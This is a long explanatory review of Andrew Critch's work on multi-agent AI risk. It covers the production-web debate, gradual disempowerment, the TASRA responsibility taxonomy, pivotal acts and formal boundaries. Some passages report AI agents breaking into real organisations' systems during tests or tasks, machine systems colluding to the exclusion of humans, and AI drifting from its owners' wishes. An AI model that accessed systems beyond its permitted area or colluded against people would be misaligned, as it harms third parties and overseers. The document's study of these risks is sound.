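In the comments, Christiano asked how the disaster could happen if each firm's AI really served its shareholders. He agreed that such a firm would automate, trade within the web and reinvest most of its income. But he argued that shareholders eventually want something from their investments and also want to stay alive, so if oxygen ran short, an aligned AI should work as hard to secure it as it does to build factories. He also asked why an aligned chief executive wouldn't explain the danger to the board and ask for help. Vanessa Kosoy, another AI safety researcher, similarly objected that the story's management software isn't aligned with the people using it.

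Critch answered with a story about an automated chief executive that is highly but imperfectly aligned. At first it meets regularly with the board, which corrects its course. These meetings slow the company down, so the board tells it to act without them. The AI may warn that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less well, but the board tells it to go ahead anyway. Each company's board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they fail to agree, and competition law may stand in the way. Critch said he should have used the words "bargaining failure" more often in the original post.

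Christiano replied that this was a central example of misalignment. Alignment research is meant to prevent AI that keeps its owners happy from day to day while drifting away from what they really want, and AI that behaves well only when someone can check. Critch prefers to treat alignment as a matter of degree. In his version, each board accepts a small loss of alignment to compete, and these losses add up.

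The disagreement is partly about words, but it also has practical consequences. Christiano thinks the easiest remedy is to build systems that remain loyal without constant checking. Critch expects companies to keep working on that, so he would direct additional researchers to the bargaining problem. He added that he wasn't asking Christiano to stop working on alignment.

### How much does caution cost?

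Both men agreed that supporting humanity would cost a rich machine economy very little in the long run, but they disagreed about whether owners who pay this cost would lose control before then. Christiano gave an example in which the average saving rate is 99% and yours is 95%. He estimated that your share of the world's wealth would fall by only about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. If wealth grows at a rate proportional to saving, the loss is only about a third.

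But the result depends heavily on the size of the handicap. If meetings with the board made a company grow at half the normal rate, it would grow only 100-fold while the economy grew 10,000-fold, and its share would fall by 99%. Critch's story works only if the handicap is large, like this one, or small but very long-lasting. He didn't give an estimate.

Critch described two cultures, A and B, that both want to preserve human values. Within A, a group that cares only about power and efficiency gradually becomes dominant and makes A more productive. B copies A to keep up. Critch thought such groups might work together more easily than the cultures they came from, because simple goals are easier to share than complicated human values. Christiano wanted a concrete example. He argued that an American manufacturer that freely shared its methods with Chinese rivals would lose money, so competition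 should select against this kind of cooperation. Critch planned to address the confusion in a new post.

Carl Shulman argued in the same discussion that governments would step in. By his figures, the United States, its NATO allies and Japan had a combined output of more than $40 trillion, and China more than $14 trillion, out of a world total of more than $130 trillion. He argued that honest AI advisers would warn these countries' leaders that they were about to die, and that a deal would be feasible because few countries would be involved. Critch was less confident. He saw a 10% or greater chance this century that competing cultures would give up control of their technology until humanity died out, compared with at most about a 3% chance of a takeover by a single power.

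Shah thought the story needed both failures and would stop being plausible if people made either much less severe. His best guess was that technical researchers could do slightly more good by working on alignment, but he thought a researcher's own interests mattered more than this difference. Critch agreed that both failures were necessary and that personal interest mattered more.

### What evidence would separate the two views?

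An experiment could separately vary how faithfully AI agents serve their owners and how strongly they compete. The results would support Christiano if faithful agents caused no harm even under fierce competition, and Critch if they still caused harm until the competition eased. Companies could also measure how much growth they lose by having people review an AI's decisions, since the two men estimate this loss so differently.

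Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's experiments with language models that write programs for games come closest. The kinds of model that spread varied with the game, as Critch would expect. But the models that took over the Coin Game had been told to maximise their own payoff, while Christiano has in mind agents that look after their owners' wider interests. The experiment didn't test what would happen if every agent did that.

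In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues argue that a group of agents can be unsafe even if each agent is safe on its own. They consider agents controlled by a single organisation, such as separate ones for hiring, computer access and payroll. Each can pursue a sensible objective and still contribute to a poor result for the organisation. This makes Critch's claim more plausible, since independent companies are under even less central control. However, the report is a guide to analysing such failures and doesn't estimate how often they occur.

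In the summer of 2026, 700 of OpenAI's agents broke into a competitor's systems while trying to solve a problem, according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). The incident shows that agents can do serious damage together while pursuing an ordinary goal. But one company ran all 700 agents, so the incident is poor evidence for a process that would continue no matter which company took part.

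### From competing firms to gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends this kind of argument from companies to culture and the state. It argues that humanity could permanently lose its influence through steady improvements in AI, without a sudden jump in ability or any AI system setting out to seize power. David Krueger, who wrote ARCHES with Critch, is a co-author, and the introduction cites a later paper by Critch and Russell.

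They start by asking why large institutions serve people as well as they do. Voting and consumer choice are part of the answer, but institutions have also always needed human work. In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Consumers have money to spend because someone needs their labour. If AI does the work more cheaply, they lose that income. A state funded by taxes on AI companies also has less reason to respond to its citizens.

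Several pressures push companies to hand work over to AI. Companies that insist on close human supervision lose business to those that don't. An AI system can be copied for the cost of the computing power, while training a person takes years. Rules on wages and working conditions apply to people but not to machines. And once people expect AI to take over a job, they have less reason to learn it, which makes the switch to AI more likely.

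Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two possible results. In *relative* disempowerment, people may remain rich but control a shrinking part of the economy. In *absolute* disempowerment, they struggle to afford food, land and energy because machines can outbid them. Problems in one part of society can also worsen problems in another. For example, companies that profit from replacing people can use the money to influence politics and public opinion, weakening the laws that might have protected human jobs.

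This makes the argument broader than Critch's story and gives a reason the safeguards might fail together. Shulman relied on governments to stop reckless companies, but by then those governments might depend on the companies for their income. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions isn't enough, and that no one has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

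Other researchers have since described parts of this path in more detail. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that people will probably have to compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with independent AI agents. If the teams are more efficient but their output reflects human values less well, important work could drift away from those values while people are still doing some of it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a path in which people lose their jobs and can no longer afford to live. It recommends managing much of this risk after AI reaches the economy, partly by making sure people's needs are met.

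### Objections to gradual disempowerment

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* estimates that such outcomes are about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power in a few human hands or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. It questions whether handing decisions to AI is bad, because people are often selfish and incompetent, and aligned AI might handle difficult problems better and increase our real control over events. It also asks whether people could deal with the problems as they appear.

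In an online discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, another critic expects AI systems to be aligned well enough that people can easily prevent serious lying and tampering with measurements, and so would at least know what was happening. But the critic agrees that this safeguard would be hard to recover once lost.

Some defenders of existing institutions say that people could live on shares in the AI economy, or on taxes that states collect from it. That could provide an income, but it doesn't settle who makes the decisions. Shareholders and voters need influence to enforce their claims, and Kulveit and colleagues expect them to lose it.

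*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets a stricter test for permanent disempowerment: people must lose both meaningful influence over civilisation and every realistic way of regaining it. Depending on AI isn't enough, because people often delegate decisions while keeping the power to change the rules. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that gradual scenarios tend to assume that AI keeps improving without interruption while people lose power. That assumption needs its own defence, since unemployment and political unrest could slow AI development.

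One of the paper's authors, commenting on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, says that even giving every person a fully aligned AI representative might not solve humanity's shared problems, but isn't certain. The author thinks this depends mainly on whether such problems get easier or harder when everyone becomes smarter at the same time. If several small states in an arms race all had brilliant AI diplomats, they might negotiate a peace, or they might use increasingly clever threats and commitments against each other. Shulman and Critch disagreed over a similar question in 2021.

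### Critch's later forecast

By October 2024, Critch had become much more pessimistic. He estimated an 85% chance that AI would lead to human extinction by 2050. Of this, 35 percentage points came from people losing control of one of the first systems with general human-level intelligence. The other 50 came from what he calls *industrial dehumanization*, in which people survive the arrival of these systems but gradually hand the economy over to them. Even if humanity got through the first danger, he thought it had about a one-in-four chance of surviving the second.

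These are personal forecasts, and Critch said he didn't expect debate to change his view of how soon such AI would arrive. In November 2024, he defended the slower scenario in *Andrew Critch vs. Liron Shapira*, a Doom Debates podcast debate about whether extinction would be fast or slow. Its summary gives the same 85% figure and describes industrial dehumanization as his most likely scenario.

Critch's explanation had also changed. He now divided the economy into industries that machines need, such as mining, construction and manufacturing, and industries that serve people, such as healthcare, farming and education. He expected the first group to grow at the expense of the second because between 1% and 10% of people would tolerate it. Some of them might care only about their own goals, while others might welcome machines as humanity's successors. He drew on conversations with hundreds of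 colleagues to estimate how common these attitudes are among AI developers.

This partly answers Christiano's question from 2021. An AI system can serve its owner faithfully and still help end humanity if the owner doesn't mind. But this answer also makes the process less agent-agnostic, because the outcome depends on a minority with particular attitudes. One commenter pointed out that people who would strongly oppose extinction hold most of the world's economic and political power. If so, the main problem may be getting them to recognise the danger in time.

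Critch chose to work on healthcare because he wants industries that serve people to remain rich and influential. Healthcare appealed to him partly because its customers are human. A sceptic asked how such industries could keep their influence over regulation if people had no economic, political or military power. Critch replied that they couldn't, and that people had to keep some of that power to survive.

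Others have also become more worried, though not always about the same thing. Krueger told the L.A. Times in September 2026 that people are handing AI more and more power as it automates the economy. A co-author of the disempowerment paper writes in Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026) that extinction, whether quick or gradual, could be more likely than not, and calls for an international ban on developing more powerful AI. Christiano now sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). His warning is more urgent than it was in 2021, but that doesn't mean he has accepted Critch's explanation.

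### When AI systems cooperate without us

The 2021 post doesn't mention open-source game theory, but Critch has connected the two. In October 2024 he recalled that he had concluded around his time at MIRI that researchers would neglect multipolar risks. He first tried to address those risks through open-source game theory, then through work with video games, and then through healthcare.

The boards in his story face a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each would prefer that all of them keep supervising their AI systems, but each gains by cutting back while the others don't. If the boards could read one another's procedures, each could adopt a rule like DUPOC's and keep supervising once it had verified that the others would too. In the 2021 comments, Critch gave smart contracts, agreements that software carries out automatically, as an early example of technology for "radically mutually transparent and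 cooperative strategies". Kosoy thought that aligned AI systems might establish much of this cooperation themselves, because even a small chance that others would become more cooperative would give them a reason to do the same.

But cooperation between the players can be bad for everyone else. Suppose the ferry companies Alder and Birch each choose between high and low fares. Both earn more if both charge high fares, but each is tempted to undercut the other. If they let DUPOC-like programs that can read each other set the fares, both will charge high fares and the islanders will pay more. The bounded Löb theorem still applies, because the islanders aren't players and their losses don't appear in the payoffs. The three organisations that peacefully divide the Earth in version 1d are a more extreme case.

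In a November 2020 post on research areas, Critch warned that research on cooperation between AI systems could help fleets of machines cooperate or collude "at the exclusion of humans". People might gradually lose their rights and influence, and machines that cooperate better and faster might eventually replace them altogether.

This outcome could be more likely because some promises are easier to state and verify than others. Two automated firms can easily verify a promise to deliver 1,000 tonnes of steel, but a promise to protect what people value is much harder to state or verify. Firms that cooperate only when they can verify the other side's behaviour would therefore agree more easily about production than about human welfare. Critch described a similar pattern in his replies to Christiano, in which AI systems succeed at bargaining over simple objectives but fail at bargaining over complicated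 ones.

However, the theorem doesn't imply that people must lose out. An AI system representing the islanders could be as readable as those representing Alder and Birch, and could take part in the same agreements. The islanders would need enough bargaining power for the companies to want a deal with them. They would also need their representative to stay loyal when they couldn't follow the negotiations. Critch's work on cooperation doesn't provide that loyalty, so the islanders would still need the alignment research that Christiano defends.

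## How can harms to society from AI be classified by responsibility?

*TASRA: a Taxonomy and Analysis of Societal-Scale Risks from AI* (Critch and Russell, 2023) classifies the ways AI could harm society by who is responsible. The classification depends on whose actions lead to a harm, whether those people form a unified group, and whether they act deliberately. A harm is "societal-scale" if it affects a whole society, and harm to individuals counts if it is widespread enough.

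Most earlier papers on such large harms dealt with a single misaligned system. Critch and Russell wanted to include harms from many interacting systems and from deliberate misuse. Critch (2023) announced the paper in a forum post, also titled *TASRA*, and wrote that many of the paper's ideas wouldn't be new to the forum's readers. He hoped it would persuade people elsewhere that "logically exhaustive arguments" are a good way to find risks.

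### The decision tree

The classification starts from the assumption that AI technology has led to societal-scale harm. It then uses five yes-or-no questions, and the first "no" determines the type of harm.

1. Is there a unified group, such as a company, a military or a social movement, that is primarily accountable for creating the technology? If not, the harm is Type 1, *diffusion of responsibility*.
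2. Do the creators expect the technology to have a major impact on society? If not, the harm is Type 2, *bigger than expected*.
3. Do they expect it to pose a substantial risk to society? If not, the harm is Type 3, *worse than expected*.
4. Do they intend it to harm anyone? If not, the harm is Type 4, *wilful indifference*.
5. Are the creators mainly acting for a state? If not, the harm is Type 5, *criminal weaponisation*. If so, it is Type 6, *state weaponisation*.

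### Stories and remedies

The production web is one of the paper's two stories about Type 1. In the other, scientists release a free algorithm that can predict whether a person will be arrested. Employers use it to screen applicants, so people who resemble past offenders can't find work, and some of them steal to get by. The police use the same algorithm to decide whom to investigate, and each arrest seems to confirm its predictions.

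Critch and Russell want governments to regulate algorithms as they regulate food and drugs. A little lead in one meal does no noticeable harm, but years of such meals can damage a population's mental health, and individual customers can't detect the problem. Critch and Russell also call for institutions that monitor how algorithms interact worldwide, and for a new technical discipline to support those institutions. The discipline could begin by adapting the diagrams engineers use to describe IT systems.

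In a Type 2 story, a chatbot that gives advice on stress does well in a six-month trial, then spreads until more than half of people in their twenties use it. Groups of friends get the same advice to take some distance from their problems, and they quit their jobs or leave college together. The paper's remedy is to build systems that predict and limit their own impact, taking into account how many copies are running. For example, a suggestion to have lunch in Central Park gives one person a pleasant walk, but would fill the park if a million copies of the bot made it.

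Type 3 harms come from products that their makers expected to do a lot of good. In one story, an email assistant learns that people accept its suggestions more often when it makes them nervous about offending someone. After several years, much of the population has become anxious and distrustful. The company had measured how much people used the assistant, but not how it made them feel. Critch and Russell think assistance games would help somewhat, but a full model would need at least four players: the system, its creators, its users and the rest of society.

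The company in the Type 4 story automatically tests changes to its product and keeps those that attract more users. The system learns to gain users by creating problems that only the company's tools can solve. Some employees object, and one arranges an outside audit, but the auditors can't understand the system and find no fault. Critch and Russell therefore recommend interpretable systems and industry rules requiring companies to track their products' effects on users' well-being.

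The paper has no stories for the last two types because the dangers are easy to imagine, such as someone making a delivery drone carry explosives. Critch and Russell suggest countering criminals by adding a check that blocks harmful uses and then scrambling the program's code so that nobody can remove the check. The rigorous methods for scrambling code were too slow to be practical when they wrote. They hope that war between states could be prevented if AI helped to negotiate treaties or if rivals shared control of powerful systems, but they call this a long shot.

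The remedies for Types 4 and 5 conflict, because auditors need code they can understand and scrambling makes code unreadable. A company could show auditors the original and release only the scrambled version, but the auditors would then need a way to confirm that the two programs do the same thing.

### What "exhaustive" guarantees

Safety engineers use a similar method called fault tree analysis. They start with a failure and repeatedly divide its possible circumstances, making sure that each division leaves nothing out. Each question in Critch and Russell's tree has a "yes" or "no" answer, so every harm falls into exactly one type, including harms that nobody has thought of yet.

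An exhaustive taxonomy is easy to make, though. Critch and Russell point out that one could also divide all harms by whether the day of the month is a prime number, which would be exhaustive but useless. A taxonomy is valuable only if its questions help people find new risks or decide what to do about them.

The questions also need to have answers, and "Do the creators intend harm?" has no single answer if ten companies built the technology for different reasons. Critch and Russell criticise an earlier taxonomy by Roman Yampolskiy for assuming that a system's creators share one intention. The first question in their taxonomy puts such cases in Type 1, which they describe as a "hedge" in case Types 2 to 6 leave something out. Type 1 is therefore broad enough to include both unfair hiring and the end of humanity, as long as nobody in particular is accountable.

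A case can seem to fit several types because it isn't clear who the creators are. The scientists who wrote the arrest-predicting algorithm look like a unified group, so a literal reading of the first question would rule out Type 1. Responsibility is diffuse only if one also counts the employers and police who use the algorithm. The delivery drone raises the same problem. The paper discusses it under Type 5, but also lists the unexpected repurposing of a research prototype as an example of Type 2. Which type applies depends on whether someone who modifies a system becomes its creator.

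The answers can also change over time. The company in the Type 4 story may not have expected harm when it began its tests, which would make the early damage Type 3. The harm became Type 4 once its employees had explained the problem and the company carried on anyway. Critch and Russell don't specify when to ask the questions.

Some of the names are narrower than the branches they describe. Suppose a company warns everyone that its technology is dangerous and spends heavily on precautions, but still causes a disaster. The disaster would count as "wilful indifference" despite these efforts, because the company expected a substantial risk and intended no harm. This could easily happen, since AI executives were among those who signed a public statement about extinction risk a few weeks before the paper appeared.

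The tree is therefore better suited to searching for overlooked risks than to assigning blame. Someone planning safety measures can go through all six types and ask what each would look like. If a real case fits several types, it makes sense to consider the remedies for all of them.

### First case: an economy that no one controls

Suppose an economy like the production web develops. Many companies built its systems, and none is primarily accountable. The answer to the first question is no, so any resulting harm is Type 1.

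This answer treats the whole economy as the technology. But suppose one company had sold the management software that all the others use. If we treat the software as the technology instead, a unified group created it, probably expecting a major impact. The harm is then Type 3 if the company saw no substantial risk, and Type 4 if it saw the risk and sold the software anyway. A regulator could use both answers, by requiring the software company to test its product and by monitoring the whole economy.

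Monitoring the economy requires tracking how companies' AI systems affect one another, as well as inspecting each company. Critch and Russell mention a proposal by Jason Matheny, the head of the research organisation RAND, to make companies report computing clusters of more than about 1,000 AI chips. Such reports would show how much computing power each company has, but not how the companies' systems interact. Critch and Russell want some institution to monitor these interactions worldwide and judge whether people can still shut the automated economy down. They leave open whether this should be a government agency, an international body, a professional organisation or the public. They also say little about how to prevent such an institution from abusing what it knows.

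Someone can be responsible for stopping a harm even if no company is primarily responsible for causing it. In the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts assign the main responsibility for addressing AI risks to developers of general-purpose AI and to governance bodies, such as governments and regulators. They consider users and the public the most vulnerable. The tree doesn't cover who should address a risk or who is most vulnerable to it, because its questions are only about the people who created the technology.

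### Second case: a test that reached real companies

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which one of the company's Claude models gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems during testing. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which a player breaks into a practice system to find hidden text. Tarre's *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests* (2026) reports that their instructions described a simulation without internet access. The test environment was in fact online, which Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the models were also deliberately run without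 cyber safeguards.

Any of these incidents can serve as the example. None harmed a whole society, so strictly speaking they fall outside the tree. But suppose a model had broken into thousands of companies in the same way.

The answer to the first question is probably yes, because Anthropic created the model. Irregular shares responsibility for the test, but two companies working together are hardly a diffuse collection of creators.

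The second question is harder because Anthropic presumably expects its models to have a major impact once people use them, but it expected this test to have none. If the question is about the test, the harm is Type 2, for which Critch and Russell give a lab leak as an example. If it is about the model, the third question applies. A company that tests how well a model can hack probably thinks the model could be dangerous, which leads to the fourth question. The answer to the fourth question is no, because Anthropic didn't intend to harm the organisations, so the harm is Type 4.

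Type 2 is the better answer because it describes what went wrong. "Wilful indifference" would be fair only if the people running the test had known the environment might be online and hadn't cared. Type 2 also suggests remedies. Engineers can check that a test environment is sealed before they turn off a model's safeguards. They can also try to build models that avoid affecting anything outside their permitted area, even when told that nothing around them is real.

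However, all five questions are about people, not the model's behavior. Anthropic later published an alignment assessment of these incidents and a fourth, from January 2026, that its first search had missed. Engineers need that kind of analysis too, because a model that attacks a company it has identified as real needs a different fix from one misled by its instructions.

### Classifying by how agents fail together

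Hammond, Chan and colleagues' *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) adds the detail that Type 1 lacks by distinguishing three kinds of failure. In *miscoordination*, agents have the same goal but can't work together. In *conflict*, agents with different goals fail to cooperate when they could all benefit. In *collusion*, agents cooperate where people want them to compete, as in a market.

Hammond and colleagues demonstrate miscoordination with two language models that control cars. They trained one to move right for emergency vehicles, following US rules, and the other to move left, following Indian rules. The two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. If different companies had made the two models, a large-scale version of this failure would fall under Type 1 in Critch and Russell's tree. With Hammond and colleagues'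 taxonomy, an engineer can also see that the models lack a shared convention.

Hammond and colleagues add seven risk factors, including selection pressures and unstable feedback loops, and don't claim that their list is exhaustive. The stock market crash of May 2010, which Critch and Russell give as an example of Type 1, shows why this detail is useful. Hammond and colleagues note that, according to more recent studies, high-speed trading algorithms contributed to the crash but didn't cause it. They classify the crash under feedback loops and network effects, and point to automatic trading halts as a remedy, which a regulator can introduce without deciding who was to blame.

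Critch and Russell also discuss legal liability, which often depends on whether someone failed to take reasonable care. If neither the developer nor the user of an agent intended a harm or should have expected it, both may escape liability. Critch and Russell's classification depends on what the creators *did* expect, while a court may consider what they *should* have expected. Harm from a company that never considered the dangers of its product would fall under Type 2 or 3, but a court might still find the company negligent.

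### Classifying by causes and domains

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) collects other people's classifications of AI risks. The March 2026 version of its database, maintained at MIT and the University of Queensland, contains 1,725 risks from 74 documents. It sorts the risks by cause, based on whether a human or an AI system causes the harm, whether the harm is intentional, and whether it happens before or after deployment. It also sorts them by subject into seven domains, such as privacy and misinformation, which are divided into 24 subdomains.

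Each question about causes has a third option, "other", for unclear or mixed cases. Like Type 1, it keeps the classification from leaving anything out. The Claude incidents show why it is needed. The break-in was arguably intentional if the model caused the harm, since its task was to break into a system, but the harm was unintentional if the people who left the environment online caused it.

*TASRA* is one of the 74 documents. Slattery and colleagues found risks in it from only 4 of their 24 subdomains: weapons and mass harm, competitive dynamics, governance failure, and lack of capability or robustness. This doesn't contradict *TASRA*'s claim to be exhaustive, because a privacy disaster would also fit somewhere in the tree. But a reader might never think of one, and a regulator can use the 24 subdomains as a checklist to avoid such gaps.

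The repository has its own gap in multi-agent risks, where *TASRA* is strongest. Only 7% of the documents include the "multi-agent risks" subdomain, and Slattery and colleagues listed none of *TASRA*'s risks under it, although the production web consists of many interacting systems. One expert quoted in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, suspects that interactions between AI systems could be a key way for people to lose control, because nobody will be able to keep track of millions of AI agents.

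The table applies the three approaches to the two cases.

| Taxonomy | Economy that no one controls | Claude model in a real company's systems |
|---|---|---|
| Critch and Russell | Type 1 | Type 2, if the harm had been large enough |
| Hammond and colleagues | Conflict, made worse by selection pressures | Out of scope, because a single model could do this alone |
| Slattery and colleagues | Multi-agent risks, or loss of human agency | Dangerous capabilities |

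### Does the taxonomy use open-source game theory?

Critch and Russell don't mention open-source game theory, program equilibrium or Löb's theorem, and they don't cite Critch's 2016 paper or his 2022 paper on institutions. They do draw on his other work by using the vocabulary of single and multiple delegation. Under Type 6, they also cite research on one AI system that serves principals with different beliefs, including the trade-off between fairness and cooperation.

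Critch and Russell come closest to open-source game theory when they say that AI systems, or teams of people and AI, could end up in a Prisoner's Dilemma, each undoing the others' work. They say that researchers will need a good formal theory of many systems serving many people. They don't mention programs like DUPOC, which offer one way out of a Prisoner's Dilemma. Hammond and colleagues, who include Critch's 2022 co-author Michael Dennis, discuss agents that can read each other's code as a way to build trust. They cite the 2022 paper when they note that the idea has not yet had practical applications.

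The theorems and the taxonomy both concern interactions among many agents, but the theorems are about predicting outcomes, while the taxonomy is about who is responsible for them. When the ferry companies Alder and Birch let DUPOC-like programs set their fares, anyone with enough time could read the code and prove in advance that both would charge high fares. But each company wrote only its own program, so neither would be primarily accountable for the outcome. If companies throughout the economy did the same, the harm would be Type 1.

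## How does Critch propose to divide power among many agents?

Critch wants humanity to move to a safer path, but he opposes relying on one group strong enough to stop all the others, even when no single company is accountable for a disaster. Such a group might carry out a *pivotal act*, which is one large action, by a single person, institution or AI system, that moves humanity from a dangerous path to a safer one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-author of the 2014 paper on program cooperation, gives the example of a developer that uses a powerful AI system to destroy all the world's GPUs, the chips on which AI companies train their models. He has argued that nothing much gentler would work.

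### One act or many

In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), Critch accepts one of Yudkowsky's main premises, that an AI system too weak to be dangerous would also be too weak to stop every other developer from building a dangerous one. Anyone who wanted to stop them all single-handedly would therefore need a system that is itself a serious risk, which Critch considers a good reason not to try.

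He also worries about the side effects of a lab planning its act. Rivals who learn of the plan will fear that the lab is about to destroy the world by mistake, and they may rush to carry out their own version first. The lab also has to hire people willing to break property laws and violate national borders. Its chief executive might wonder whether one of them will walk out with a thumb drive and use the AI against the company for some greater good. Critch thinks these side effects could outweigh the benefits of the act or prevent it from happening.

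His alternative is a *pivotal process*, in which many institutions each make part of the change. He imagines an "AI immune system" in which the internet is much more secure and a network of devices can shut down equipment that seems to be running rogue AI agents with an electromagnetic pulse. This would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it all on the world, but a pivotal process if one company designed the devices and various states installed them in their own territory. Critch argues that a pivotal process is safer because the world changes a piece at a time. He also argues that it is easier because nobody has to fear a single group with drastic plans, though he doesn't predict that humanity will manage it.

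Yudkowsky replied in the comments that the plan sounded less frightening only because it was vague. He asked who would monitor every computer in the world, what would happen to countries that refused, and whether the result would be a global dictatorship. He wrote that he had talked about burning GPUs "to be frank about these things being scary". Another commenter thought the pulse devices might amount to missiles, and that a system in the United States that detected a rogue AI in China would have to attack another country, perhaps on a false alarm. A third suspected that any software complex enough to recognise rogue AI would also be complex enough for the AI to hack.

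These objections seriously weaken the immune system as an example. Twenty states that force a twenty-first to accept the devices are still using force. But Critch's point about intentions still holds, because states can negotiate in the open, start on their own territory and stop if the first devices work badly. A lab acting alone gets one attempt, and everyone else has to trust it. Timing is the harder problem for Critch, and the post gives no timetable. Yudkowsky is worried about a competitor six months or a year behind the leader, and a treaty that takes five years won't stop that competitor.

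Critch bases this argument on how labs, their employees and governments would react to a plan. He doesn't model any of them as programs, and he doesn't mention open-source game theory.

### What belongs to each agent

If power stays divided, agents need some idea of where one agent's authority ends and another's begins. Critch took up this question later in 2022 in his *«Boundaries» Sequence*, which, according to its introduction, aims to connect a concept missing from the foundations of game theory to existential risk. That concept is the boundary, which separates the inside of a living system from everything outside it. Examples include cell membranes, skin, garden fences, firewalls and national borders. In *«Boundaries», Part 1*, Critch writes that boundaries are missing from the axioms of both game theory and bargaining theory.

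Utility functions can leave out facts that affect a deal. Suppose the ferry company Alder wants to use a pier on land owned by its rival, Birch. Using the pier is worth 10 to Alder and costs Birch 4, and the companies agree to split the gains from any deal equally. If Alder may not use the pier without a deal, the gains are 6, so Alder pays Birch 7 and each company gains 3. If Alder can use the pier anyway, a deal adds nothing, so Alder pays nothing. The companies value the pier the same in both cases, but the price changes because it depends on whether Birch is entitled to refuse, which neither company's utility function includes.

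Critch prefers to treat boundaries as more fundamental than preferences, although one could also describe Birch's right to refuse as just another thing Birch wants. He expects boundaries to have a special role in bargaining because outsiders can check fairly objectively whether someone has crossed one, which is much easier than checking how much Birch minds.

### The definition

To make this checkable, Critch divides the state of the whole world at each time t into four parts:

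- the *viscera* V, the inside of the system;
- the *active boundary* A, which the inside mainly controls, such as the system's actions;
- the *passive boundary* P, which the outside mainly controls, such as the system's perceptions;
- the *environment* E, everything else.

The two boundary parts should form an approximate *directed Markov blanket*. A Markov blanket is a set of variables that separates two parts of a system, so that once you know the blanket's state, learning about the outside gives you no more information about the inside. The blanket is "directed" because it has separate channels for influence going in and out, and "approximate" because some influence bypasses any real boundary.

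Critch measures the leaks with conditional mutual information, written I(X; Y | Z). This is the amount that learning Y tells you about X when you already know Z, and one bit is the information in a fair coin toss. The leak inward is *infiltration*, and the leak outward is *exfiltration*:

infiltration = average over t of I(Vₜ₊₁, Aₜ₊₁ ; Eₜ | Vₜ, Aₜ, Pₜ)

exfiltration = average over t of I(Pₜ₊₁, Eₜ₊₁ ; Vₜ | Aₜ, Pₜ, Eₜ)

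One can also use the maximum over time instead of the average.

For Alder, the viscera might be its internal records and discussions, the active boundary its announcements, and the passive boundary its incoming mail. Birch is part of the environment. Suppose Birch tosses a coin every day to decide whether it wants Alder's fares to be high or low. If Birch writes to Alder asking for that fare and Alder agrees, infiltration is zero, because anyone who has read Alder's mail learns nothing more about the fares from seeing the coin. If Birch has instead broken into Alder's pricing software and sets the fares directly, the coin determines the fares but the mail contains no information about them, so infiltration is one bit per day.

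Exfiltration works the same way in the other direction. Suppose Alder tosses its own coin to choose tomorrow's fares, and a spy tells Birch the result. If the spy is always right, one bit leaks out each day. If the spy is wrong 11% of the time, about half a bit leaks out. If Alder had already announced the fares, the spy would tell Birch nothing new, so exfiltration would be zero.

The last part of Critch's definition is about decisions. He looks for a rule that predicts what the system will do next from its viscera, actions and perceptions, without using information about the environment. If such a rule predicts Alder perfectly, infiltration must be zero. If Birch controls the pricing software, no such rule can predict the fares, because Alder no longer decides them. Critch also requires a living system to make decisions that keep it going as a system of this kind. He wants humanity to survive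 in this sense, still making its own decisions, and wants AI to respect that.

Crossing a boundary is not always a violation. Critch gives the example of two single-celled organisms, Alex and Bailey, that open their membranes to exchange DNA. If Bailey's own decision rule leads it to open its membrane, Alex has crossed Bailey's boundary without violating it. Critch sees a similar principle in the Belmont Report, the US guidelines for research on human subjects, which require scientists to respect people's ability to decide for themselves. He regards science as a kind of superhuman intelligence, and the report as one of the clearest statements of how such an intelligence should treat people.

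### Does the definition work?

One critic objected that the leaks depend on which histories of the world one considers. If nobody tries to break into Alder's office, infiltration is zero whether or not the door has a lock. But a good boundary should hold up under attack, so the critic thought the definition should account for what would happen if someone intervened. Another commenter said that Markov blankets are hard to define for things that move. If a grasshopper might jump left or right, no fixed set of places separates its inside from its outside.

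A third, more basic objection is that agents have no clear reason to start from existing boundaries instead of working out which boundaries would best serve their goals. Two companies, for example, might do better to merge. Critch suspects that colonies of very different living systems tend to develop standard ways of respecting one another's boundaries, and that one could prove a theorem about this. He calls the idea speculation, and without the theorem it remains unclear why agents would settle on existing boundaries.

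Critch's formal definition of boundaries doesn't use readable source code or Löb's theorem. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, he describes the mutual transparency of agents as "information permeability of boundaries" and calls it an important part of real-world ethics, but he doesn't apply a result about programs to boundaries there.

### Norms among strangers

Critch makes a direct link in *Acausal normalcy*, a post about *acausal trade*. In such a trade, parties that can't communicate or affect each other still reach an agreement, because each can work out how the other reasons. Suppose we care about animals and a distant civilisation cares about beautiful paperclips. We might make some paperclips because we expect the other civilisation to give some animals happy lives in return.

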